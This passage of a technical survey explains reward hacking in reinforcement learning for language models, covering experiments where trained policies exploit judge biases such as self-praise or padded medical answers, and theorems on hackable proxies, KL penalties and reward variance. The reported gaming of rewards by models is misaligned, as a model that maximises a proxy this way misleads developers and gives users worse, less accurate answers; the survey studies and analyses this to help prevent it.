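A real judge has many biases, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added known biases to the reward. (This is a different Wang from the lead author of *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.) One judge scored each output against the rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the output had a chosen feature. They trained Qwen3-4B with four such features on a dataset of instructions with constraints and a dataset of health questions. The table gives the step at which exploitation began, meaning that the gap between the two rewards and the share of high-scoring outputs with the feature had both passed set thresholds.

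| Feature that earned the bonus | Instructions | Health questions |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | never | 68 |
| Praise of its own answer | 478 | 460 |
| A particular layout | 301 | never |

Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy hardly ever produced the feature in the two runs where exploitation never began, and that longer training might have changed this. In the other six runs, the policy tended to exploit a feature sooner if the feature already correlated with good answers in the first 60 steps. Self-praise, which took longest to be exploited, was more common in bad answers, so training towards better answers discouraged it. Six runs is a small sample, but the explanation fits how policy gradients work. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) report a related pattern for judges of mathematical answers. The policy first exploits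 the flaw with the highest product of two rates, how often the policy produces it and how often the judge accepts it.

Tricks that were harder to perform spread more slowly after they were discovered. Five of the six spread rapidly, but the layout spread slowly. When Wang and colleagues directly asked the untrained model for each one, it got the layout right 66 per cent of the time and each of the others at least 95 per cent of the time.

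The bonuses hurt performance. Training on health questions raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 without a bonus, but the score fell to 36.1 with the bonus for self-praise. A natural bias may well be weaker or less consistent than these bonuses, so developers can't use the step counts to judge how long they can safely train.

### When the rubric omits what matters

To test for rubric error, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from the initial model with answers from the medical policy trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it could see the rubric, but preferred the initial model on 78.4 per cent when it could not.

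On a scale from 1 to 7, the panel without the rubric rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher than the initial model for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The judges on this panel were instructed to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors, which may have enlarged the difference. Each configuration also had only one training run, but the initial model was ahead in the other three runs too, and by more under the weak judge.

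The rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2 per cent of the weight, and those that require it to be correct or to leave something out carried 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of criteria that answers met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent for the first type and fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent for the second. Answers grew to 2.8 times their original length and contained more false claims. Listing the facts an answer should mention is easier than listing every way it might mislead, which nobody can do.

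A rubric can also contain the right criteria but combine them badly, as with answers A and B. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-4B with a weighted sum of medical rubric criteria as the reward raised its score on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of criteria that physicians wrote to test whether an answer gets the main decision right. When a user wrote only that their baby had a fever, the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

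The researchers could see the incentive before training began. Naming one more relevant item in an answer, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by 0.9 points, which was no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it.

They then grouped the criteria so that an answer earned a group's weight only by meeting every criterion in it. If the first two criteria about warfarin formed a group, answer A would earn 0 and answer B only 0.15, while an answer that met both would earn at least 0.85. Grouping the medical criteria without rewording them recovered a third of the loss on the physicians' criteria. Making answers 42 per cent shorter recovered almost none of it, so length was not the main problem. In the full method, certain failures, such as delaying urgent care, also cancel a group's credit. The model trained this way scored 36.8,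 still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

The weighted sum failed in only some domains. In medicine, two judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model in 66 and 94 per cent of pairs, but in creative and practical writing they preferred the trained model almost every time.

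## When maximising a proxy is guaranteed to help

Most of the evidence so far comes from training on a particular proxy and looking at the result. With a theorem, a developer could use the relation between the two rewards alone to determine, before training, whether a policy that raises $V_P$ must also raise $V_G$. Several such theorems exist, but a developer can check few of their assumptions directly.

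### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

The oldest result concerns a designer who already has the right reward, but whose agent learns from it too slowly. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, asked which bonuses this designer can add without changing the best policy. Their method gives every state $s$ an arbitrary number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and pays a bonus of

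$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

whenever action $a$ takes the agent from $s$ to $s'$. Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Every policy that is optimal with the bonus is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

In lecture slides on the paper, Klassen (2016) gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at its goal. If the designer adds 3 points for every step forward, a forward step earns 2 points and a backward step loses 1. The bicycle then gains a point each time it goes forward and back, and it can do this forever. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, a backward step loses 4 points. Going forward and back then loses 2 points, as it did before the bonus. Randløv and Alstrøm made this mistake in 1998, when they rewarded a learning agent for cycling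 towards a goal but did not penalise it for cycling away. The agent rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

The bonuses are harmless because they cancel. With $\gamma=1$, the bonuses an agent collects between two states add up to the difference between the states' potentials, whatever route it takes. For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far. If finished outputs have potential zero, the bonuses for any complete output add up to $-\Phi(\text{prompt})$. This shifts the reward of every output for a prompt by the same amount, so their advantages under GRPO stay the same. This kind of shaping can only change how credit is spread over the tokens. The bonus that Chang and colleagues gave for a boxed answer did not cancel, because the policy kept it when the output ended.

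Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other kind of added reward can change the best policy in some environment, so a designer who wants to use one must know something about the environment. Wiewiora (2011) showed that, for several learning algorithms, adding a potential has the same effect as changing the initial value estimates, so it changes how the agent learns but not what it is learning to do. Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy for the designer's original reward, so it can't correct errors in that reward.

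### Proxies that can never mislead

A stricter demand is that no increase in $V_P$ should ever lower $V_G$. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards *hackable* if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$V_P(\pi)<V_P(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad V_G(\pi)>V_G(\pi')$$

and *unhackable* otherwise. They proved that, over all stochastic policies (those that may choose at random), two rewards are unhackable only if they order every policy in the same way or if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives all policies the same expected reward.

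Raising the expected proxy reward $V_P$ can lower the expected true reward $V_G$ even when the proxy ranks every output correctly. Suppose a prompt has a good, a fair and a poor output, with true rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the proxy scores them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. A policy that produces the good output 70 per cent of the time and the poor one otherwise has $V_P=V_G=0.75$. Switching to the fair output every time raises $V_P$ to 0.8 and lowers $V_G$ to 0.6.

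The proof is short if any mixture of policies is itself a policy, which is true when a language model's whole output counts as one action. Suppose neither reward is trivial and the two never disagree. Then some policy $\pi^*$ is best under both rewards, and some policy $\pi_\bot$ is worst under both. Varying the proportions in a mixture of these two gives every value of $V_P$ and $V_G$ in between. So any other policy $\pi$ has the same $V_P$ as one mixture and the same $V_G$ as a possibly different one. If their proportions differed, a mixture with a proportion between them would beat $\pi$ on one reward and lose to it on the other. The rewards never disagree, so the proportions must be equal, and both rewards rank all policies in the same order. For a language model, the proxy must therefore be the true reward multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant for each prompt.

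Skalse and colleagues proved the same result for policies whose expected reward is within any fixed distance of the best, and for nearly deterministic policies. The result does not hold for a finite set of policies, where useful unhackable proxies always exist. In their example, a robot can either clean or skip each of three rooms (an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen), which its owner values equally. A proxy that rewards cleaning two of the rooms is unhackable, but one that rewards only cleaning the attic is hackable, because it gives more reward for a clean attic than for a clean bedroom and kitchen.

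Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are "almost certainly hackable" and that developers should validate any policy trained on one before deploying it. They also call their definition arguably too strict, and caution that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. The theorem proves only that a harmful change of policy exists, not that training would ever make it. With the proxy that overrates the fair output, for example, the policy that maximises the proxy still produces the good output every time, so a developer who trains to the end loses nothing.

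### Low average error

Developers usually train a reward model until its average error on the training data is small. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in a summary of their ICML paper, asked when a small error guarantees a good policy. They define a policy's *regret* as the gap between the best possible $V_G$ and the policy's $V_G$, divided by the gap between the best and worst possible $V_G$. They call a data distribution $D$ safe if, for every reward model whose average error on $D$ is below a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true reward's range, any policy that is optimal for that reward model has regret below a chosen limit $L$.

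Their first result sounds reassuring. If $D$ gives every output some probability, it is safe once $\epsilon$ is small enough. For a task that ends after one output, their formula requires at least

$$\epsilon<\frac{L}{\sqrt2}\,\min_{x,y}D(x,y)$$

so the permitted error shrinks with the probability of the rarest prompt and output. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{50}$ outputs of ten tokens, and the rarest can have a probability of at most $10^{-50}$. No reward model will reach that accuracy. Nor is the formula needlessly strict, since Fluri and colleagues show that it is within a factor of $\sqrt2$ of the best possible.

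This happens because an error on a rare output hardly affects the average. Suppose the good and fair outputs each make up 49 per cent of the training data and the poor one makes up 2 per cent. A reward model that scores the first two correctly but gives the poor output 0.91 instead of 0.4 has an average error of 0.0102, or 2 per cent of the true reward's range. The policy that maximises this model's reward always produces the poor output, so its regret is 1, the highest possible.

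Collecting different data may not help. If there are at least $1/\epsilon$ bad policies whose outputs don't overlap, every data distribution is unsafe, because none can cover all of them well. Fluri and colleagues think this may be true of chatbots. A harmful answer can be written in many languages and styles, for example with a cat emoji in place of every space, and at least one style will be rare in the data. They prove a similar result for RLHF with a KL penalty, provided that for each prompt some bad output is sufficiently unlikely under the reference policy.

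These are worst-case results, so a single bad reward model makes a distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce it. Fluri and colleagues point out that deep learning often does much better than its worst case, and they leave open how far their theorems explain failures such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training). The reward model that scored the poor output 0.91 had to be wrong in exactly one place, and in the harmful direction. Real reward models do make such errors, as the judge that accepted gibberish showed, but the theorems give no estimate of how often.

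### Correlation and distance from the starting policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) make weaker assumptions about the proxy and restrict the policy instead. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks their goal under behaviour they have seen or imagined. For example, average speed is a reasonable proxy for traffic flow when people are driving. But a simulated traffic controller trained to maximise average speed learned to block the on-ramps with self-driving cars, so that traffic on the motorway moved fast while the cars stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely.

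They therefore require only that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation $\rho$ over the outputs of the initial policy. They also define reward hacking differently from the narrow sense used so far. It occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower $V_G$ than the initial policy, so a decline from a peak doesn't count if the policy still ends above where it started. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition and notes that it is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition.

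The distance between policies is the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y|x)}-1\right]$$

which is zero if the policy hasn't changed and very large if it often produces outputs that used to be rare. With $\sigma_G$ and $\sigma_P$ for the standard deviations of the two rewards under the initial policy, the theorem is

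$$\frac{V_G(\pi)-V_G(\pi_{\text{init}})}{\sigma_G}\ \ge\ \frac1\rho\left(\frac{V_P(\pi)-V_P(\pi_{\text{init}})}{\sigma_P}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}\right)$$

for any policy that produces only outputs the initial policy could produce.

The inequality takes three steps to derive:

1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the initial policy, and call them $g$ (true) and $p$ (proxy). Then $p=\rho g+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,e$, where $e$ is an error that is uncorrelated with $g$ and also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
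2. When the policy changes, the averages change too, by $\Delta p=\rho\,\Delta g+\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\Delta e$.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, $\Delta e$ is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Substituting this and solving for $\Delta g$ gives the theorem.

The penalty term is therefore the most that the new policy could have gained from the proxy's errors alone. It is smaller when the correlation is higher or the policy has moved less.

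### A worked example with three outputs

Take the same three outputs again, with a proxy that slightly overrates the poor one.

| | Good | Fair | Poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| True reward | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Proxy reward | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

Under the initial policy, the true reward has mean 0.743 and standard deviation 0.156, and the proxy has mean 0.552 and standard deviation 0.070. Their correlation is high, at about 0.88. But the proxy is highest for the poor output, so the policy that maximises $V_P$ always produces it.

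For that policy, $V_G$ falls from 0.743 to 0.4, a change of $-0.343/0.156\approx-2.19$ standard deviations. The proxy gain is $0.088/0.070\approx1.25$ standard deviations. The poor output is now 50 times as likely, so $\chi^2=1/0.02-1=49$, and the penalty is $\sqrt{(1-0.88^2)\times49}\approx3.35$ (using the unrounded $\rho$). The lower bound is $(1.25-3.35)/0.88\approx-2.39$. The actual change of $-2.19$ is above it, so the theorem holds. Because the bound is negative, it correctly doesn't guarantee that this policy improves $V_G$.

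The bound is useful for a milder policy. Suppose the policy produces the good output 95.5 per cent of the time, the poor one 4.5 per cent, and the fair one never. Then $\chi^2\approx0.96$, and the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.58 standard deviations. The actual gain is 0.86 standard deviations, which raises $V_G$ to 0.878.

If we choose the best of $n$ samples, the guarantee is soon lost as $n$ grows. When the proxy's scores for a prompt follow a continuous distribution, $\chi^2=(n-1)^2/(2n-1)$, which is about $n/2$ for large $n$. With normally distributed scores and $\rho=0.88$, the theorem guarantees a gain of about 0.55 standard deviations at $n=16$. By $n=64$ the bound is negative, so a gain is no longer guaranteed. Training can change a policy much more than this. If a policy makes each token of a 1,000-token output 1 per cent more likely, the whole output becomes about 21,000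 times as likely. If this is typical of its outputs, the proxy score would have to rise by about 69 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed a gain.

### Why a high correlation can still be useless

Laidlaw and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't guarantee that any policy will improve on the initial one. One reason is that the correlation covers all prompts together, and a proxy may give easy prompts higher scores than hard ones without ranking the answers to each prompt correctly. Suppose an easy prompt has two outputs with true rewards 0.9 and 0.8, which the proxy scores 0.8 and 0.9. A hard prompt has outputs with true rewards 0.2 and 0.1, which the proxy scores 0.1 and 0.2. If all four cases are equally common, the correlation is 0.96. But the proxy gives the worse output a higher score for both prompts, so every change of policy that raises $V_P$ lowers $V_G$. Policy gradients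 compare only outputs for the same prompt, so a developer should measure the correlation within prompts.

The theorem suggests maximising $V_P(\pi)-\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$ with $\lambda=\sigma_P\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. Laidlaw and colleagues compared this penalty with the usual KL penalty in an RLHF experiment, using a large reward model as the ground truth and a smaller one as the proxy. The initial policy scored 16.37 on the large model, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94. These are medians of five runs, and the scores with the KL penalty had a standard deviation of 0.27, so the advantage of chi-squared is uncertain. Both results also use the coefficient that scored best on the large model, and a developer without the true reward could not select it this way.

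For agents that act over many steps, how the developer measures distance from the initial policy also matters, because a small change in each action can lead to situations that policy rarely reached. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that usually gave only slightly less insulin left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare how often the initial and trained policies reach each situation and take each action there. They prove that penalising only differences between actions can give almost no general guarantee. The two approaches are the same for a model that answers once but differ for an agent that uses tools.

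### Preparing for the worst true reward

A correlation of 0.88 with the proxy is compatible with many true rewards. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, look for the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. In standard deviations of the true reward, the guaranteed gain is

$$\rho\,\Delta p-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})-(\Delta p)^2}$$

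where $\Delta p$ is the gain in proxy reward, again in standard deviations. The derivation is the same as before with the roles of the two rewards exchanged, writing $g$ as $\rho p$ plus a part uncorrelated with $p$. The subtraction of $(\Delta p)^2$ makes the difference. Part of the policy's movement produced the gain in proxy reward, and only the rest can have done hidden harm.

For the policy that always produces the poor output, this bound is $-2.19$, which equals the actual change. With three outputs, fixing the mean, the spread and the correlation leaves only two possible true rewards, and the one in the example is the worse of the two for this policy. The other gives the good, fair and poor outputs about 0.85, 0.61 and 1.43, which would make the "poor" output the best. A developer can't tell from the correlation which of the two is right. For the milder policy, which still produces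 the poor output 4.5 per cent of the time, the robust bound is 0.86 and again equals the actual gain.

Liu and colleagues report that their method had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method in all five test environments. They have to assume a value for $\rho$, and a lower value makes the policy more cautious. Neither method protects against outputs that the initial policy never produces, because the correlation doesn't constrain the true reward of those outputs.

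### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

The KL penalty grows much more slowly than chi-squared when a policy puts more probability on rare outputs. Moving entirely to the poor output gives a KL divergence of only $\log50\approx3.9$, but a chi-squared of 49. If that output had started with a probability of one in a billion, the KL divergence would be about 21 and the chi-squared about a billion. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that this slow growth can make the KL penalty useless.

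The result depends on the tail of the proxy's scores under the initial policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding $t$ falls more slowly than any exponential in $t$. If the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any target $M$ and any budget $\varepsilon$, there is a policy with $V_P>M$ and a KL divergence from the initial policy below $\varepsilon$.

To build one, shift probability onto outputs that score above $t$ until they make up a share $c/t$ of what the policy produces. Each scores more than $t$, so $V_P$ rises by at least about $c$. The KL divergence is about

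$$\frac ct\,\log\frac{c/t}{P(r_P>t)}$$

Suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $1/t^3$ and the target gain $c$ is 10. At $t=1{,}000$, 1 per cent of the policy's outputs score above $t$, and the KL divergence is about 0.15. At $t=1{,}000{,}000$, the KL divergence is 0.0003, for at least the same gain. If the scores followed a standard normal distribution instead, the KL divergence at $t=1{,}000$ would be about 5,000. Using chi-squared divergence instead of KL also prevents the policy from achieving this gain with very little divergence, because with the $1/t^3$ tail the chi-squared divergence is about $c^2t$, which grows with $t$.

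Meanwhile the policy is almost the same as before on nearly every output, so $V_G$ hardly changes if the true reward is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. The theorem shows that such policies exist, but whether training finds one depends on how training proceeds. The developer sees enormous proxy rewards but gets a policy about as good as the initial one, so the outcome isn't reward hacking in the narrow sense.

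If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then $V_G$ grows without limit as the developer weakens the KL penalty. Light tails aren't enough if the errors only average zero at every level of true reward, without being independent of it. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The proxy is exact for outputs more than one standard deviation from the mean, but for outputs closer to the mean it has a normal error with standard deviation 2. Very high scores then come almost entirely from outputs in this middle range with large positive errors. As the developer selects for higher scores, the average true reward therefore levels off at one standard deviation above the mean.

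They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 outputs from Llama 7B-chat looked roughly normal. A search for high-scoring token sequences found one that beat the average by 1.9 points, but it was so improbable that producing it 1 per cent of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13, and doing so would add only about 0.02 to the expected reward. Neither test rules out higher scores. The declines that Gao and colleagues measured involved OpenAI's reward models, which Kwa and colleagues did not test. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in those models probably depended on the true reward, but allow that they may have been heavy-tailed even if the open models' errors aren't.

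A bounded reward, such as a verifier's 0 or 1, prevents catastrophic Goodhart. At $\beta=0.1$, the KL penalty lets the odds between two outputs change by a factor of at most 22,000, so an output that started at one in a billion stays rare. At $\beta=0.03$, the limit is $3\times10^{14}$, which is too high to keep such an output rare. Bounding a reward can also introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues mention a trading agent that would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

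With the three outputs, the KL penalty keeps $V_G$ above its starting value of 0.743 as long as $\beta$ stays above about 0.008. As $\beta$ falls, $V_G$ rises to a peak of about 0.86 near $\beta=0.035$, then declines towards 0.4. Finding the peak requires knowing the true rewards.

### When wrong answers still teach something

A proxy can also be useful even if it isn't a good thing to maximise. In *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, Zhu, de Souza and colleagues (2024) consider a developer with many comparisons from cheap raters and a few from experts. In their example, two patients of similar age report a headache every morning. A student doctor blames stress and prescribes painkillers for both, while an experienced doctor orders a blood test for both. The student is wrong each time but correctly treats the two cases as alike.

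Zhu and colleagues prove that such data reduce the number of expert comparisons needed if four conditions hold:

- The expert gives two prompts the same distribution of answers exactly when the cheap rater does.
- Every distribution of answers the expert would give is one the cheap rater gives to some prompt, even if it is the wrong prompt.
- A small number $D$ of coordinates is enough to describe all of these distributions.
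- Prompts that the cheap rater answers in nearly the same way also get nearly the same answers from the expert.

Training then has two stages. The first trains a policy on the cheap data, so the model learns one mapping from prompts to points in the $D$-dimensional space and another from those points to answers. The second freezes both mappings and uses the expert data to train only an adapter between them, which moves each point to where the expert would put it. In the example, the adapter would learn to replace painkillers with a blood test for this kind of headache.

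Without the cheap data, the number of expert comparisons that is sufficient grows with $D'$, the dimension of a general-purpose description of prompts, which is much larger than $D$. Halving the tolerated error multiplies the sufficient number by roughly $2^{D+2}$ with the cheap data and $2^{D'+2}$ without it. For $D=10$ and $D'=1{,}000$, the factors are about 4,000 and $10^{301}$. These factors come from upper bounds, so real training may need far fewer comparisons in either case. The proof also assumes that the first stage has learned its parts perfectly, and the 2024 version of the paper has no experiments.

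The first condition rules out many cheap raters. Zhu and colleagues expect medical students to meet it, but not crowd workers without medical training, who may not notice what distinguishes one headache from another. Developers also need expert data, because training on cheap data alone, however much there is, can only recover the cheap rater's policy.

### What a developer would have to know

| Result | Knowledge needed | Possible source |
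|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping (Ng and colleagues) | The right reward, before any bonus | Only tasks with an exact check |
| Unhackable proxies (Skalse and colleagues) | How the true reward orders all policies | None that wouldn't make the proxy unnecessary |
| Low average error (Fluri and colleagues) | How much of the data covers each kind of bad output | A list of bad outputs, which is never complete |
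| Chi-squared bounds (Laidlaw and colleagues; Liu and colleagues) | The correlation under the initial policy, and how far the new policy has moved | Expert grades for a sample of outputs, and the two policies' probabilities |
| Tails of errors (Kwa and colleagues) | The largest errors, and whether they depend on the true reward | Adversarial search, or a bounded reward |
| Cheap and expert data (Zhu and colleagues) | Whether cheap raters group prompts as experts do | Prompts that both have answered |

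The chi-squared bounds look the most practical, because a developer can estimate $\rho$ by having experts grade a sample of the initial policy's outputs. But the estimate can be badly wrong when the outputs that the proxy overrates are rare, because the sample may miss them. In the three-output example, a sample of 100 outputs has a 13 per cent chance of containing no poor ones. The correlation across the good and fair outputs alone is exactly 1, so the recommended penalty would be zero, and the developer would train the policy to produce the poor output every time. If the poor output had started at 0.02 per cent instead of 2 per cent, the sample would miss it 98 per cent of the time. Grading fresh outputs during training would reveal the problem, because the poor output becomes common as the policy changes.

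## Why an accurate reward model can train a model slowly

The theorems on hackability, correlation and tails describe where training on a proxy can lead, but not how long it takes to get there. Speed matters because developers usually stop long before a policy reaches the maximum of its reward. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) ask what makes the ground truth reward rise quickly. Ranking accuracy alone isn't enough, because a reward model can put every pair of outputs in the right order and still score them so close together that the policy hardly changes.

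### Reward variance

The reward variance for a prompt is the average squared distance between an output's score and the policy's mean score:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r_P(x,y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r_P(x,y)-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}[r_P(x,y')]\big)^2\Big]$$

Suppose a policy produces two outputs equally often, and a proxy scores them 0.9 and 0.1. The mean is 0.5 and each score is 0.4 away from it, so the variance is 0.16. A second proxy scores the same outputs 0.51 and 0.49, which gives a variance of 0.0001. Both proxies rank the outputs in the same order, so they have the same ranking accuracy.

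Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the proxy, because outputs that the policy rarely produces contribute little to it. A proxy can use its whole range of scores and still have a variance near zero if its extreme scores all go to such outputs. For a verifier that returns 0 or 1, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of the policy's outputs that the verifier accepts. In Clay and colleagues' film quotation experiment, the variance started at about 0.034 for the model that learned the task and 0.005 for the one that never did.

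### From low variance to slow training

Suppose a single trainable number $\theta$ sets the probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ of the better of the two outputs. The gradient of the expected proxy reward is then $p(1-p)$ times the gap between the two scores. At $p=0.5$ the gradient is 0.2 for the first proxy and 0.005 for the second. The first gradient is 40 times the second at every value of $p$, so the second proxy takes 40 times as long to bring the policy to any given $p$.

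For a real language model, Razin and colleagues argue in three steps:

1. The gradient is small. Choose a threshold $c$. Outputs that score within $c$ of the mean contribute at most an amount proportional to $c$. By Chebyshev's inequality, the remaining outputs have a total probability of at most $\mathrm{Var}/c^2$, and their contribution is at most proportional to that. The two limits balance when $c$ is about $\mathrm{Var}^{1/3}$, so the gradient is at most a constant times $\mathrm{Var}^{1/3}$.
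2. The gradient also stays small for a while. Higher derivatives of the objective shrink along with it, and the variance can grow no faster than a constant times $\mathrm{Var}^{4/3}$.
3. The parameters therefore stay near their starting values for a time of order $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$. Until they move, no expected reward can rise much, whether proxy or ground truth.

The time needed to raise either reward by $\gamma$ is then at least

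$$t_\gamma\ \ge\ \frac{C}{\big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{init}}}[r_P(x,y)]\big)^{1/3}}$$

where the average runs over the training prompts. $C$ depends on $\gamma$, the KL coefficient, the maximum output length and how strongly the parameters affect the next token. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum time tenfold.

The bound can't predict how many steps a run will need, because $C$ shrinks with the square of the output length and is tiny for outputs of several hundred tokens. The bound is also loose, differing by a factor of about 12 between the two proxies above when the true factor is 40. (For policies with one trainable number per output, the proofs use a tighter bound, with a square root instead of the cube root, which gives exactly 40.) It also works in only one direction, since high variance doesn't guarantee fast training. *MMR1* (2025)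 gives a partial converse for REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient method, by showing that the expected improvement in the proxy reward is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. But the ground truth reward may not improve with it.

*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui et al., 2026) measured these gradients while training agents that act over several turns, with prompts sorted into six groups by reward variance. The gradient from the task reward grew steadily from the lowest-variance group to the highest, while the gradient from the KL penalty and a similar entropy term was the same in all six. On low-variance prompts, these two terms therefore had more influence than the reward. Training only on the highest-variance prompts improved results in planning, mathematics, web navigation and code.

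### An inaccurate proxy can be faster

Take four equally likely outputs and two proxies, one perfectly accurate and one that orders the last three outputs backwards.

| | $a$ | $b$ | $c$ | $d$ | Pairs in the right order | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | | |
| Accurate proxy | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 6 of 6 | 0.000125 |
| Inaccurate proxy | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 3 of 6 | 0.157 |

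If each output has its own trainable number, the true reward at first rises 28 times as fast under the inaccurate proxy as under the accurate one. The inaccurate proxy correctly scores the best output far above the other three, and its mistakes about those three have little effect.

Razin and colleagues prove a much more extreme version. For any initial policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model under which a given gain in true reward takes arbitrarily long. There is also a reward model that gets almost every pair wrong, yet under which the policy achieves the same gain in a time of order $1/\pi_{\text{init}}(y|x)$, where $y$ is one sufficiently good output. It scores $y$ far above everything else and misorders the rest. With 1,000 possible outputs, it would rank at most 0.2 per cent of pairs correctly. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and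 others slowly, so this result doesn't make accuracy harmful.

The best reward model therefore also depends on the initial policy. For example, a problem might have a short algebraic proof and a short geometric one. One reward model gives 1 to the algebraic proof and −1 to every other output, and a second does the same for the geometric proof. A policy that writes the algebraic proof 20 per cent of the time and the geometric one 0.01 per cent of the time has a reward variance of 0.64 under the first model and 0.0004 under the second. For a policy with these two frequencies swapped, the variances are swapped too. Both policies can start with the same expected true reward, but each learns quickly from only one of the models. A benchmark that gives every reward model a single score can't show this dependence on the policy.

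### The experiment with a perfect but slow reward model

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used the reward model ArmoRM as the ground truth. They trained a policy, Pythia-2.8B, on 8,284 prompts from UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, and compared six proxies. Five were reward models trained on comparisons that ArmoRM had labelled. They differed in the share of training prompts whose outputs came from the policy, with the rest taken from UltraFeedback. The sixth was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts, which preserves the ranking of outputs for each prompt but removes almost all the spread in scores on that half. The researchers normalised all the proxies to the same overall scale.

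| Proxy | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 0.660 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 1.000 |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 1.000 |

After one epoch, which covered half of the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.834 with reward variance and −0.283 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. The average of variance and accuracy, with accuracy measured on both the policy's outputs and UltraFeedback's, had the highest correlation, at 0.940. That makes sense, because variance affects how fast the proxy reward rises and accuracy affects how much of that rise carries over to the true reward.

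The shrunken ArmoRM has a large effect on these figures because it has the highest accuracy and the lowest variance, so its slow progress counts against accuracy and in favour of variance. The other five proxies rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy, so the rank correlation without the shrunken model is the same for both, and the published correlations imply that it is 0.6. They also imply that the shrunken model came fifth of the six, ahead of the reward model trained on none of the policy's outputs. The experiment is good evidence that a perfectly accurate reward model can be slow, since the shrunken model was built to be slow, but it is much weaker evidence that variance matters more than accuracy among reward models that developers would actually train.

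The repeat experiments, all with the smaller Pythia-1B, support the same conclusion. The table shows the correlation between each measure and the gain in true reward.

| Experiment | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Variance and accuracy averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.834 | −0.283 | 0.940 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.892 |
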